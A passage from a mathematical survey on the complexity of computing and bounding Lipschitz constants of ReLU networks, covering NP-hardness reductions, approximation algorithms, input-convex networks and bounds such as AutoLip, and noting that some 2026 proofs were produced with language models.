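Linear independence simplifies the proof but isn't necessary. The three-unit example lacked it, and the longest vector in the zonotope of the weight vectors still gave the Lipschitz constant. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give a short proof of this for any weight vectors. Let $Z$ be the zonotope of all sums $\sum_ju_jw_j$ with $0\le u_j\le1$. The output $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ is the largest value of $u_j\,w_j\cdot x$ over $u_j$ between 0 and 1. Since one can choose each $u_j$ separately,

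$$f(x)=\max_{z\in Z}z\cdot x.$$

Let $z^*$ be the longest vector in $Z$ and $R$ its length. Moving from $y$ to $x$ changes each $z\cdot x$ by at most $R\|x-y\|$, so it changes the maximum by no more than that, and $K\le R$. For the other direction, start at the origin, where $f=0$, and move a distance of 1 towards $z^*$. The output rises to at least $z^*\cdot z^*/R=R$, so $K\ge R$. The longest vector again lies at a corner, which gives

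$$K=\max_{z\in Z}\|z\|=\max_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,h\}}\Big\|\sum_{j\in S}w_j\Big\|.$$

$K$ is the length of the longest vector obtained by adding some of the weight vectors. Das and colleagues note that researchers had long studied this as the longest vector sum problem, with applications in clustering and signal processing.

Expanding the square shows where the difficulty lies:

$$\Big\|\sum_{j\in S}w_j\Big\|^2=\sum_{j\in S}\|w_j\|^2+2\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}w_i\cdot w_j.$$

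A single unit has Lipschitz constant $\|w_j\|$, which is easy to compute. The whole network is also easy if no two weight vectors have a negative inner product, for example if they are all orthogonal. Adding a unit then never shortens the sum, so summing all the weight vectors gives the greatest length. But when some inner products are negative, whether a unit lengthens the sum depends on which other units are already in it.

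Changing the choice of active units one at a time can stop short of the best choice. For example, in $f(x)=\sigma(3x)+\sigma(-2x)+\sigma(-2x)$, the first unit alone gives a slope of 3. Adding either of the others reduces it to 1, and removing the first leaves 0, so no single change helps. But the other two units together give a slope of −4, which is the largest in magnitude. With a one-dimensional input, checking both directions is enough, but with many inputs there are up to $2^h$ candidates. At $h=100$ that is about $10^{30}$, and a computer checking a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years.

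Having exponentially many candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Finding the shortest route between two cities, for example, is easy despite the number of possible routes. To prove hardness, we can use a graph construction that *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if $p\neq1,2,\infty$* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) uses for matrix norms. The maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

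Create one hidden unit per node and one input per edge, and give each edge an arbitrary direction. A unit has weight 1 on the edges that leave its node, −1 on those that arrive, and 0 on all others. Now add the weight vectors of a group $S$ of nodes. If an edge has both ends in $S$, its entries cancel. If it has one end in $S$, the result is 1 or −1. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of edges between $S$ and the other nodes, and so

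$$K=\sqrt{\text{maximum cut}}.$$

For five nodes in a ring, the network is

$$\sigma(x_1-x_5)+\sigma(x_2-x_1)+\sigma(x_3-x_2)+\sigma(x_4-x_3)+\sigma(x_5-x_4).$$

Putting the first and third nodes on one side cuts four of the five edges, and no division of an odd ring cuts every edge, so $K=2$. The product of spectral norms is about 4.25. Every weight in this construction is −1, 0 or 1, so the hardness doesn't depend on extreme or finely tuned weights.

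### Checking a lower bound and an upper bound

If $K$ is at least $\tau$, this can be proved by giving a suitable subset of units. A verifier adds up their weight vectors and checks that the squared length of the sum is at least $\tau^2$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana therefore classify the problem of deciding whether $K$ is at least $\tau$ as NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and every yes answer has a short proof.

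A guarantee of robustness instead needs a proof that $K$ is at most $\tau$, which has to rule out every subset. If short proofs of this kind always existed, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Scaman and Virmaux ask whether $K$ is at most $\tau$. The distinction doesn't matter for computing $K$, because the exact value settles both questions.

The threshold must be chosen carefully, because $K$ can be irrational while the input to the problem must be rational. With integer weights, one can test whether $K^2$ is at least 13 by asking whether $K$ is at least 3.5, which lies between $\sqrt{12}$ and $\sqrt{13}$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana do the same in general, choosing a rational threshold in the gap between the yes-cases and the no-cases.

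The problem remains NP-hard when the inputs are restricted to a ball around the origin. Without biases, $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for $c>0$, so the steepest slope appears arbitrarily close to the origin. The problem also remains NP-hard for deeper networks, because the outputs of these networks are never negative and further ReLU layers can pass them on unchanged. Froese and colleagues extend the hardness result for general two-layer networks from Euclidean distance to all $p$-norms. For three layers, they rule out polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor, unless P equals NP.

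### One linear layer

Without a hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is easy to compute. It is the spectral norm of the weight matrix $W$, the largest value of $\|Wx\|$ over vectors $x$ of length 1. Finding it again means maximizing a convex quadratic function, $x^\top W^\top Wx$, but over a sphere, where every local maximum is also a global one.

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of $W$ by starting with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplying it by $W^\top W$ and rescaling the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component along every singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the first weight matrix of the three-unit example, starting from $(1,0)$, the first three estimates are 3.606, 3.663 and 3.670, and the third is correct to three decimals.

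For a convolution, the matrix $W$ can be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux point out that $W^\top Wx$ is the gradient of $\frac12\|Wx\|^2$, so standard software for computing gradients can evaluate it without forming $W$.

For a sum of ReLU units, the product bound replaces a hard maximization over a cube with an easy one over a ball that contains it. The Lipschitz constant $K$ is the maximum of $\|W_1^\top u\|$ over the cube $[0,1]^h$. This cube lies inside the ball of radius $\sqrt h$ centered at the origin, over which the maximum is $\sqrt h\,\|W_1\|_2$. This equals the product bound $\|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2$, because $W_2$ is a row of $h$ ones and has norm $\sqrt h$.

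Computing the Lipschitz constant of even a single layer becomes hard if one measures distances differently. One option is the $p$-norm, which the group norms apply to each unit's incoming weights. At $p=\infty$, it is the max norm, the largest absolute entry of the vector.

| Distance between inputs | Distance between outputs | Largest stretch of one linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | any $p$-norm | largest norm of a column; easy |
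| any $p$-norm | max norm | largest dual norm of a row; easy |
| Euclidean | Euclidean | largest singular value; easy |
| max norm | Euclidean | NP-hard |
| $p$-norm, $p$ rational and not 1 or 2 | the same $p$-norm | NP-hard |

The fourth row is relevant to images, where the max norm limits how much any one pixel may change. The inputs of max norm at most 1 form a cube, and the greatest stretch occurs at one of its corners. Hendrickx and Olshevsky show that when the edge weights above are arranged with one row per edge and one column per node, the greatest stretch equals twice the square root of the maximum cut.

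With the same $p$-norm on both sides there is no cube, so they have to create its corners artificially. For $p>2$,

$$|a+b|^p+|a-b|^p\le2^{p-1}\big(|a|^p+|b|^p\big),$$

with equality only when $|a|=|b|$. At $p=4$, for example, $a=b=1$ gives 16 on both sides, while $a=2^{1/4}$ and $b=0$ gives 4 on the left and 16 on the right. Applying this to neighbouring coordinates around a ring, they build a matrix whose stretch is largest exactly at vectors whose entries all have the same absolute value. There are $2^d$ of these, one for each pattern of signs, and they all tie.

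Hendrickx and Olshevsky then stack a large multiple of this matrix on top of the edge matrix. The large multiple forces the maximizing vector to lie very close to one of the sign patterns, and the edge matrix breaks the tie between them in favour of the largest cut. Computing the norm accurately enough would therefore solve the maximum-cut problem. Transposing the matrix extends the result to values of $p$ between 1 and 2. At $p=2$ the inequality is an equality for all $a$ and $b$, so every point on the sphere ties and the large multiple no longer favours the sign patterns.

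More generally, *Approximating $q\rightarrow p$ Norms* (2025) credits Steinberg with proving that the problem is NP-hard whenever the output exponent is smaller than the input exponent. For larger output exponents, Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues proved hardness in *Inapproximability of Matrix $p\rightarrow q$ Norms* (2018) when both exponents are above 2 or both are between 1 and 2, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Even for linear maps, the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute only in exceptional cases, such as when distances are Euclidean.

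### Worst-case hardness and actual networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all weights. Unless P equals NP, every algorithm for $K$ is wrong on some networks or takes more than polynomial time on some. The networks people train may not be among these hard cases. Roughgarden discusses the same issue for clustering in his introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020). Almost all natural clustering problems are NP-hard, yet fairly simple methods often work well, perhaps because the hard instances are unstructured sets of points that nobody would want to cluster.

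The networks in these proofs are just as artificial. Their weights encode a graph or a quadratic function, and all their output weights are equal. Trained weights might have some structure that makes the longest sum easier to find, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they do. It also doesn't rule out computing $K$ exactly for a small network.

For random weights much more is known. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study Gaussian weights scaled as they commonly are at the start of training. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, they prove that with high probability $K$ is within a constant factor of

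$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(e(L-1))}.$$

With 3,072 inputs and one hidden layer, this is about 55, and ten hidden layers raise it only to about 101. However, ignoring its constant, the width condition for ten hidden layers requires about ten billion units per layer. For one hidden layer, an earlier result gives the same rate at any width. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained networks to future work.

Such a formula gives the typical size of $K$ without any search, but not the exact value or a proven upper bound for particular weights. Proving such a bound can be hard even for random instances. In *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) consider a random symmetric $n\times n$ Gaussian matrix $G$ and the maximum of $x^\top Gx$ over vectors with entries $\pm1/\sqrt n$. They show that, under certain complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time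 algorithm can certify a better upper bound than the largest eigenvalue. According to the theory of spin glasses, the true maximum is about 76% of that eigenvalue for large $n$.

This is closely related to the Lipschitz problem. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity to $G$ makes it positive definite and raises $x^\top Gx$ by the same amount at every corner of the cube. One can then factor the matrix into weight vectors $w_j$, and the maximum over the corners gives the Lipschitz constant of the network $\sum_j|w_j\cdot x|$, which uses two ReLU units per term. Replacing the cube with a ball again gives the largest eigenvalue. The result shows that one can't assume an instance is easy just because it is random, but not that networks at the start of training are hard to certify, because the weight vectors here are correlated, unlike the independent ones that Dirksen and colleagues study.

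## What approximation, low input dimension and convexity change

NP-hardness rules out an exact algorithm that is fast on every two-layer network. It leaves open whether a fast algorithm could approximate $K$ closely, and whether the problem becomes easy for networks with few inputs or a convex output. The answers depend heavily on the number of layers and on how one measures distance.

### Approximation with two hidden layers

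An algorithm approximates $K$ within a factor $\rho$ if it always returns a value between $K$ and $\rho K$. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even this is hard for ReLU networks, by reduction from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. A single node is such a set, so on a graph with $N$ nodes the answer "1" is within a factor $N$ of the maximum. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm does much better. The hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of clauses with three conditions each.

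Jordan and Dimakis extend this to the Lipschitz constants $K_1$ and $K_\infty$, which use the 1-norm and the max norm, respectively, to measure the distance between inputs. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates either constant within a factor of order $N^{1-c}$, for any constant $c>0$, where $N$ is the encoding size of the network, roughly the number of bits needed to write down its weights. Their introduction calls this factor almost linear in the input dimension, and their theorem uses $d$ for both the input dimension and the encoding size, but the encoding size also grows with the number of hidden units.

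A shorter argument proves the stronger result that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard. Adding one more ReLU after a two-layer network $f$ without biases gives a three-layer network $g(x)=\sigma(f(x))$. If $f$ is never positive, $g$ is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If $f$ is positive somewhere, $g$ isn't constant, because $g(0)=0$, so its Lipschitz constant is positive. An approximation algorithm must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether $f$ is ever positive. That problem is NP-hard, as Froese and colleagues recall from earlier work.

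Deciding positivity is another problem about zonotopes. The units of $f$ with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights another, and $f$ is never positive exactly when the first lies inside the second. For example, in

$$\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(x_2)$$

the first zonotope is the diagonal of the unit square and the second is the whole square. The function is therefore never positive, and a further ReLU turns it into zero. The product bound for the resulting three-layer network is 3, although the true constant is 0.

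Allowing an additive error instead of a multiplicative one doesn't make the problem easier. With integer weights, every nonzero gradient has length at least 1, so an estimate with error below 1/2 would still distinguish a zero Lipschitz constant from a nonzero one. Multiplying the last weight by 1,000 raises that limit to 500.

### A constant factor for two-layer networks

The argument needs the second hidden layer, because one can quickly test whether a network with one hidden layer is zero everywhere. Since $\sigma(z)=(z+|z|)/2$, such a network $\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ is half the sum of a linear function and the terms $a_j|w_j\cdot x|$. Each term has a kink along the hyperplane $w_j\cdot x=0$, and only units with parallel weight vectors can cancel it. So it is enough to check that the kinks cancel within each group of parallel units and that the linear part is zero.

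If all output weights equal 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can also approximate $K$ within about 25%. In this case $K$ is the length of the longest sum of weight vectors. Let $s_j$ be 1 if $w_j$ belongs to the sum and $-1$ if it doesn't. With $w_0=\sum_jw_j$, twice the sum equals $w_0+\sum_js_jw_j$. One can give $w_0$ a sign $s_0$ as well, because flipping every sign leaves the length unchanged. Hence

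$$4K^2=\max_{s_0,\dots,s_h=\pm1}\ \sum_{i,j=0}^{h}s_is_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The relaxation replaces each sign $s_j$ with a unit vector $v_j$ and each product $s_is_j$ with $v_i\cdot v_j$. Signs are the special case in which all the $v_j$ lie on one line, so the new maximum is at least as large as the original. The new problem is a semidefinite program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

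Rounding the optimal vectors to signs shows how far the maximum can rise. We draw a random hyperplane through the origin and set $s_j$ to 1 or $-1$ according to the side on which $v_j$ lies. The expected value of $s_is_j$ is then $\frac2\pi\arcsin(v_i\cdot v_j)$. The power series of the arcsine starts with the linear term and has no negative coefficients, and the products $w_i\cdot w_j$ form a positive semidefinite matrix, so the random signs achieve on average at least $2/\pi$ of the relaxed maximum. The relaxed maximum is therefore at most $\pi/2$ times $4K^2$, and the resulting bound on $K$ is too large by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. This is a special case of Grothendieck's inequality.

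For the network built from a ring of five nodes, with $K=2$ and a product bound of 4.25, the semidefinite program gives 2.13.

No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily closely unless P equals NP. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum cut of a graph within any factor below 17/16. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses this to rule out polynomial-time approximation of those programs' Lipschitz constants within any factor below $\sqrt{17/16}\approx1.03$, under the same assumption. The same limit applies to two-layer networks, because the maximum-cut construction gives a network whose squared Lipschitz constant $K^2$ equals the maximum cut.

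When the output weights have both signs, the semidefinite program approximates the longest gradient over all $2^h$ activation patterns, including impossible ones. That can be far from $K$. The network

$$100\,\sigma(x)-100\,\sigma(-x)-99\,\sigma(x)+99\,\sigma(-x)$$

equals $x$ everywhere, so $K=1$, but activating only its first two units would give a slope of 200. The factor of 1.25 still holds if every pattern occurs, for example when the weight vectors are linearly independent.

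### Few inputs

With few inputs, most activation patterns cannot occur, and listing the linear regions becomes feasible. In the plane, $h$ lines through the origin form at most $2h$ sectors. A two-layer network with two inputs, 1,000 hidden units and no biases therefore has at most 2,000 linear regions, although there are $2^{1000}$ conceivable activation patterns. With ten inputs, the maximum number of regions is about $5\times10^{21}$.

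For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues split the regions layer by layer. Within each region, the next layer's units switch on along hyperplanes, which cut the region into at most about $h^d$ pieces. Processing all $L-1$ hidden layers therefore takes time of order $h^{(L-1)d}$ times a polynomial in the encoding size.

In this running time, $d$ appears in the exponent of $h$, whereas a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm would confine the exponential growth to a separate factor $g(d)$. At $d=10$ and $h=1{,}000$, a running time of $2^dh^2$ would be about a billion steps, compared with $10^{30}$ for $h^d$. Such algorithms exist for some related problems. For example, one can decide whether a two-layer network maps different inputs to different outputs in time $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial.

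Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs, so a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm probably doesn't exist. W[1]-hard means that the problem is at least as hard as finding $k$ nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another (a clique), with $k$ as the parameter. Complexity theorists have looked for a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for cliques for decades and believe that none exists. A reduction from the clique problem must produce a network whose number of inputs depends only on $k$, not on the size of the graph. The maximum-cut construction uses one input per edge, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

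The new reduction gives every node one of $k$ colours and asks for a clique with one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each node has its own whole number. Setting the input for red close to a node's number selects that red node. Three hidden units are enough to build a spike at a number $a$:

$$8\,\sigma(x-a+\tfrac18)-16\,\sigma(x-a)+8\,\sigma(x-a-\tfrac18).$$

This function is a spike that rises from 0 to 1 at $x=a$ and is zero wherever $x$ is more than $1/8$ from $a$. Each colour has a group of spikes at the numbers of its nodes. Each pair of colours has another group, which depends on the sum of the two inputs and has a spike at each sum that corresponds to an edge. The sum must identify the two nodes, so the construction uses numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, whose pairwise sums are all different. If the red nodes have numbers 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4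 and 8, a sum of 6 can only come from red node 2 and blue node 4.

There are $T=k+k(k-1)/2$ groups, and all of them can be positive at the same input only if the selected nodes form a clique. An additional input $y$ shifts every other input by $Ty$, so each group contributes a slope of $8T$ in the direction of $y$ when its spike is rising. A clique therefore gives a total slope of $8T^2$. Without a clique, at least one group is flat in every region, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $8(T+1)(T-1)=8T^2-8$. For a clique of three nodes, $T=6$, so the task is to distinguish 288 from a value of at most 280.

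The proof works for every $p$-norm. It also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time $g(d)\,N^{o(d)}$, where $o(d)$ is any exponent that grows more slowly than $d$. Listing the regions is therefore essentially optimal, although Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could lower the exponent by a constant factor, say from $d$ to $d/2$. For deeper networks, they also rule out replacing the exponent $(L-1)d$ with a multiple of $L+d$.

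Requiring small or sparse weights doesn't avoid the problem, because each hidden unit in the two-layer construction has only a few nonzero weights of moderate size. The gap between 288 and 280 is less than 3% and shrinks as $k$ grows, so this construction rules out only very accurate approximations. With a second hidden layer, the extra ReLU described earlier makes approximation within any factor W[1]-hard as well.

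### One input and many layers

A two-layer network with a single input has at most $h+1$ linear pieces, so its Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. Depth changes this. The tent function

$$t(x)=\sigma(2x)-2\,\sigma(2x-1)$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second half. Composing it with itself doubles the number of pieces each time. After $n$ hidden layers of two units each, the interval has $2^n$ pieces with slopes of $2^n$ or $-2^n$.

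Li and colleagues let each of these $2^n$ pieces represent one assignment of true or false to $n$ variables. For each variable, a similar composition produces a signal that has a spike of height 1 on every piece where the variable is true and is zero on the others. All spikes have the same shape, with slopes of $\pm2^{n+1}$, so the maximum of two signals has a spike exactly where at least one of the two variables is true. ReLU units can compute this maximum, and a small change to the composition gives the signal for a variable's negation.

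Now take a list of clauses with two conditions each, such as "$a$ or not $b$". Adding the signals of all the clauses gives, on each piece, the common spike multiplied by the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Hence

$$K=2^{n+1}\cdot(\text{the largest number of clauses that one assignment satisfies}).$$

Every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four possible clauses on two variables, so $K=8\cdot3=24$. Håstad proved that approximating the largest number of satisfied clauses within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard, so the same holds for the Lipschitz constant of a deep network with one input. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 4.8%.

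Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that approximating $K$ within any factor is NP-hard for networks with a single input and unlimited depth. In their network, the digits of the input indicate which variables to set to true, and each layer extracts one digit. The construction of Li and colleagues gives the same result with a small change, which is to allow three conditions per clause and take the minimum of the clause signals instead of their sum. The output then has a spike only where an assignment satisfies every clause, so $K$ is $2^{n+1}$ if such an assignment exists and 0 otherwise. Approximating $K$ within any factor would therefore solve 3-SAT.

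### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Das and colleagues list optimal control and optimal transport among the uses of these networks. Finding the input that minimizes the output takes polynomial time, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for general ReLU networks.

Convexity also helps with some Lipschitz constants. Setting all biases to zero leaves the constant of an input-convex network unchanged, so let $f$ have no biases. Then $f$ is convex and satisfies $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for $c>0$, which together give $f(x)\le f(y)+f(x-y)$. The output can therefore rise by at most $f(x-y)$ between $y$ and $x$. It rises by exactly $f(x)$ between the origin and $x$. So if $K_p$ measures the distance between inputs by the $p$-norm,

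$$K_p=\max_{\|x\|_p\le1}f(x).$$

A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The input vectors with 1-norm at most 1 form a polytope with only $2d$ corners, each with a single nonzero entry of 1 or $-1$. Computing $K_1$ therefore takes $2d$ evaluations of the network, or 6,144 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs. For the max norm, the polytope is a cube with $2^d$ corners. Evaluating the network at all of them is feasible for 20 inputs but not for 3,072. Froese and colleagues use linear programming to reach the same conclusions, that $K_1$ can be computed in polynomial time at any depth and that $K_\infty$ is fixed-parameter tractable.

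The earlier example with three hidden units is input-convex:

$$f(x)=\sigma(3x_1)+\sigma(2x_2)+\sigma(-2x_1+x_2).$$

Its values at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ are 3, 2, 3 and 0, so $K_1=3$. Its values at the corners $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are 5, 5, 3 and 1, so $K_\infty=5$.

In Euclidean distance, the inputs of norm at most 1 form a ball, which has no corners to check. The easy constant still gives a rough estimate, because the length of a gradient is at least its largest entry and at most $\sqrt d$ times that entry:

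$$K_1\le K\le\sqrt d\,K_1.$$

In the example, this places $K$ between 3 and 4.24, and the true value is 3.61. With 3,072 inputs, the two bounds differ by a factor of 55.

### The Euclidean case

Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Skutella asked at the learning theory conference COLT 2025 whether the remaining cases are also fixed-parameter tractable. Their note, *Open Problem*, states the question for zonotopes, where the problem is to find the longest vector in the zonotope. The reduction with spikes doesn't answer this question because each spike needs a negative output weight.

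In 2026 several groups independently proved that the answer is no, unless standard beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. Das and colleagues compare the proofs:

| Proof | Norms covered | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| An agentic AI pipeline | Euclidean | $2k+1$ |
| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | Euclidean | $11k+1$ |
| Cao, Qi and Wang | every rational $p$ between 1 and ∞ | $2k+1$ |
| Das and colleagues | every rational $p$ between 1 and ∞ | $2k$ for the Euclidean norm |

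Here $k$ is the size of the clique, except in the proof by Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, where it is the number of nodes in the pattern being searched for in a larger graph. The pipeline, a system in which language models work on a problem over many steps, produced its proof in July 2026.

Das and colleagues also used language models. In May 2026, two groups among them separately obtained first versions of their two reductions with fairly basic prompts. They report that the generated proofs had gaps and were hard to follow, and that much of their own work was finding the geometric ideas in them. They also note that anyone can give a model a published list of open problems, which may explain why so many solutions appeared within weeks of one another.

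All four proofs place points on a circle to encode a choice. In the version by Das and colleagues, each of the $k$ colours has two inputs, which form a plane. Node number $a$ of a colour corresponds to the point

$$u_a=\frac{(1-a^2,\ 2a)}{1+a^2}$$

on the unit circle. The first two points are $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. The points $u_a$ and their opposites $-u_a$ are the corners of a polygon. Any polygon that is symmetric about the origin is a zonotope, so a sum of ReLU units with positive output weights can compute

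$$f(x)=\max_a|u_a\cdot x|.$$

Among vectors of length 1, this function equals 1 at the points $u_a$ and $-u_a$ and less everywhere else. Halfway between the first two points, for example, it is 0.95. All nodes of the colour therefore tie for the steepest direction.

To combine the colours, let $x_i$ be the part of the input in the plane of colour $i$ and $f_i$ the function for that colour. Choose positive weights $\omega_i$ with $\sum_i\omega_i^2=1$. For an input of length 1,

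$$\sum_i\omega_if_i(x_i)\le\sum_i\omega_i\|x_i\|\le1,$$

and both inequalities are equalities only if $\|x_i\|=\omega_i$ for every colour and each $x_i$ points to a node or its opposite. The steepest directions now correspond exactly to the ways of choosing one node per colour.

Das and colleagues then favour choices that form a clique by adding, for each pair of colours, units whose total output is slightly higher when the two chosen nodes are adjacent. Such units exist because averaging $|w\cdot x|$ over all directions $w$ gives the same value for every $x$ of a given length. Adjusting this even distribution can change the output at finitely many chosen points by any sufficiently small amounts while keeping the output weights positive. A linear program finds suitable weight vectors. If the new terms are small enough, they break the ties without moving the maximum far from the encoded choices,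 and $K$ reaches a known threshold only if the graph has a clique.

A further step extends the result from the Euclidean norm to other norms. It replaces each gradient entry $z$ by the pair $1+\varepsilon z$ and $1-\varepsilon z$ for a small $\varepsilon$. Their $p$-th powers add up to

$$(1+\varepsilon z)^p+(1-\varepsilon z)^p\approx2+p(p-1)\varepsilon^2z^2.$$

Summing over all entries gives a constant plus a multiple of the squared Euclidean length. An algorithm for the largest $p$-norm could therefore also find the largest Euclidean length.

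### Approximation by testing directions

When an input-convex network has few inputs, one can still approximate its Euclidean Lipschitz constant $K$ to any accuracy. Let $z$ be the longest gradient, which has length $K$. The output in any direction $c$ of length 1 is at least $z\cdot c = K\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $c$ and $z$. With two inputs, testing a direction every 10 degrees guarantees that one is within 5 degrees of $z$, so the largest output differs from $K$ by at most 0.4%. This takes 36 evaluations however many units the network has. In the three-unit example, the direction at 30 degrees gives 3.598, and the true constant is 3.606.

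A relative error of $\varepsilon$ allows an angle of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the number of directions to test grows like $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$, apart from a factor that depends on $d$. At an error of 1%, this expression is 100 for three inputs and a billion for ten. Froese and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang obtain the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ for two-layer networks with a deterministic algorithm. An earlier method by Shenmaier samples at random and takes time of order $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$.

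Froese and colleagues use a random selection algorithm to replace the $h$ units of a two-layer input-convex network with about $d\log d/\varepsilon^2$ others. With high probability, this changes the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$. One can then list all the regions of the smaller network. This method has a longer worst-case running time than Shenmaier's, but Froese and colleagues suggest that it may be faster in practice.

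The growing exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is unavoidable unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. Under that condition, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm can achieve a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in time $g(d)$ times a polynomial in $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$. They bound how much an input loses by not encoding a valid choice. With $m$ candidates on a circle, any sum of weight vectors that misses the polygon's corners falls short in squared length by a fraction of at least $1/(6(m^2+1)^2)$. This gap shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows, so an algorithm with a polynomial dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ could detect it and solve the original graph problem.

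In the table below, distance is Euclidean unless stated, and "hard in $d$" means W[1]-hard with the input dimension as the parameter.

| Setting | Exact constant | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, positive output weights | NP-hard and hard in $d$ | factor 1.25 in polynomial time; below 1.03 NP-hard |
| Two layers, output weights of both signs | NP-hard and hard in $d$ | factor 1.25 if every activation pattern occurs |
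| Three or more layers | NP-hard and hard in $d$ | any factor NP-hard |
| One input, two layers | at most $h+1$ slopes to compare | not needed |
| One input, unlimited depth | NP-hard | any factor NP-hard |
| Input-convex, 1-norm | $2d$ evaluations | not needed |
| Input-convex, max norm | NP-hard, but $2^d$ evaluations suffice | not needed for small $d$ |
| Input-convex, any depth | NP-hard and hard in $d$ | factor $\sqrt d$ from $2d$ evaluations; factor $1+\varepsilon$ from about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ evaluations for fixed $d$ |

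## Upper bounds that can be computed, and what each ignores

Anyone who needs a guarantee for a large network has to settle for an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant $K$. The cheapest bounds use one number per layer, and the more expensive ones solve an optimization problem involving every hidden unit. The example with three hidden units will serve to compare them:

$$f(x)=\sigma(3x_1)+\sigma(2x_2)+\sigma(-2x_1+x_2),$$

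with $K=\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$ and a product bound of 6.36.

### The product bound and AutoLip

Computing the product bound requires running power iteration once per layer, and automatic differentiation makes this practical even for convolutions. Scaman and Virmaux handle a layer $g$ with a bias by subtracting the layer's output at zero and taking the gradient of $\frac12\|g(v)-g(0)\|^2$ at the current vector $v$. Each step of the iteration takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the layer.

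Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so a product of estimates taken before convergence is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above by repeatedly squaring $W^\top W$ and taking the matching root of the Frobenius norm. For the first matrix of the example, it gives 3.77 and then 3.68, compared with the true value of 3.67. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) mentions Gram iteration as an option for convolutions.

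Many networks are not a plain stack of layers. AutoLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, extends the product bound to any program made of operations with bounded derivatives. It goes through the operations in order and gives each one a number $B_k$, starting with $B_0=1$ for the input:

$$B_k=\sum_{i<k}\max\|\partial_i g_k\|\,B_i,$$

where $g_k$ is the $k$-th operation and $\partial_i g_k$ its derivative with respect to the result of operation $i$. The last $B_k$ bounds the Lipschitz constant. For a plain stack of layers it equals the product bound.

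AutoLip can be exact. For $\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-3\sin x|$, it returns $\frac12+\frac12+3=4$, the true constant. But it takes the worst case of each operation separately and adds absolute values, so it ignores cancellation between branches. For example, $x-\sigma(x)$ equals $\min(x,0)$ and has constant 1, but AutoLip returns 2.

The result also depends on using the right constant for each operation. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid with constant 1, but Luo and colleagues point out that it is $1/4$. In a sigmoid network with ten hidden layers, this correction lowers the bound by a factor of about a million. Scaman and Virmaux also give max-pooling a constant of 1, which is too small if the pooling windows overlap, so the resulting bound may not be valid. With windows of $3\times3$ pixels placed two pixels apart, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows, so the constant is 2.

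### SeqLip and misaligned layers

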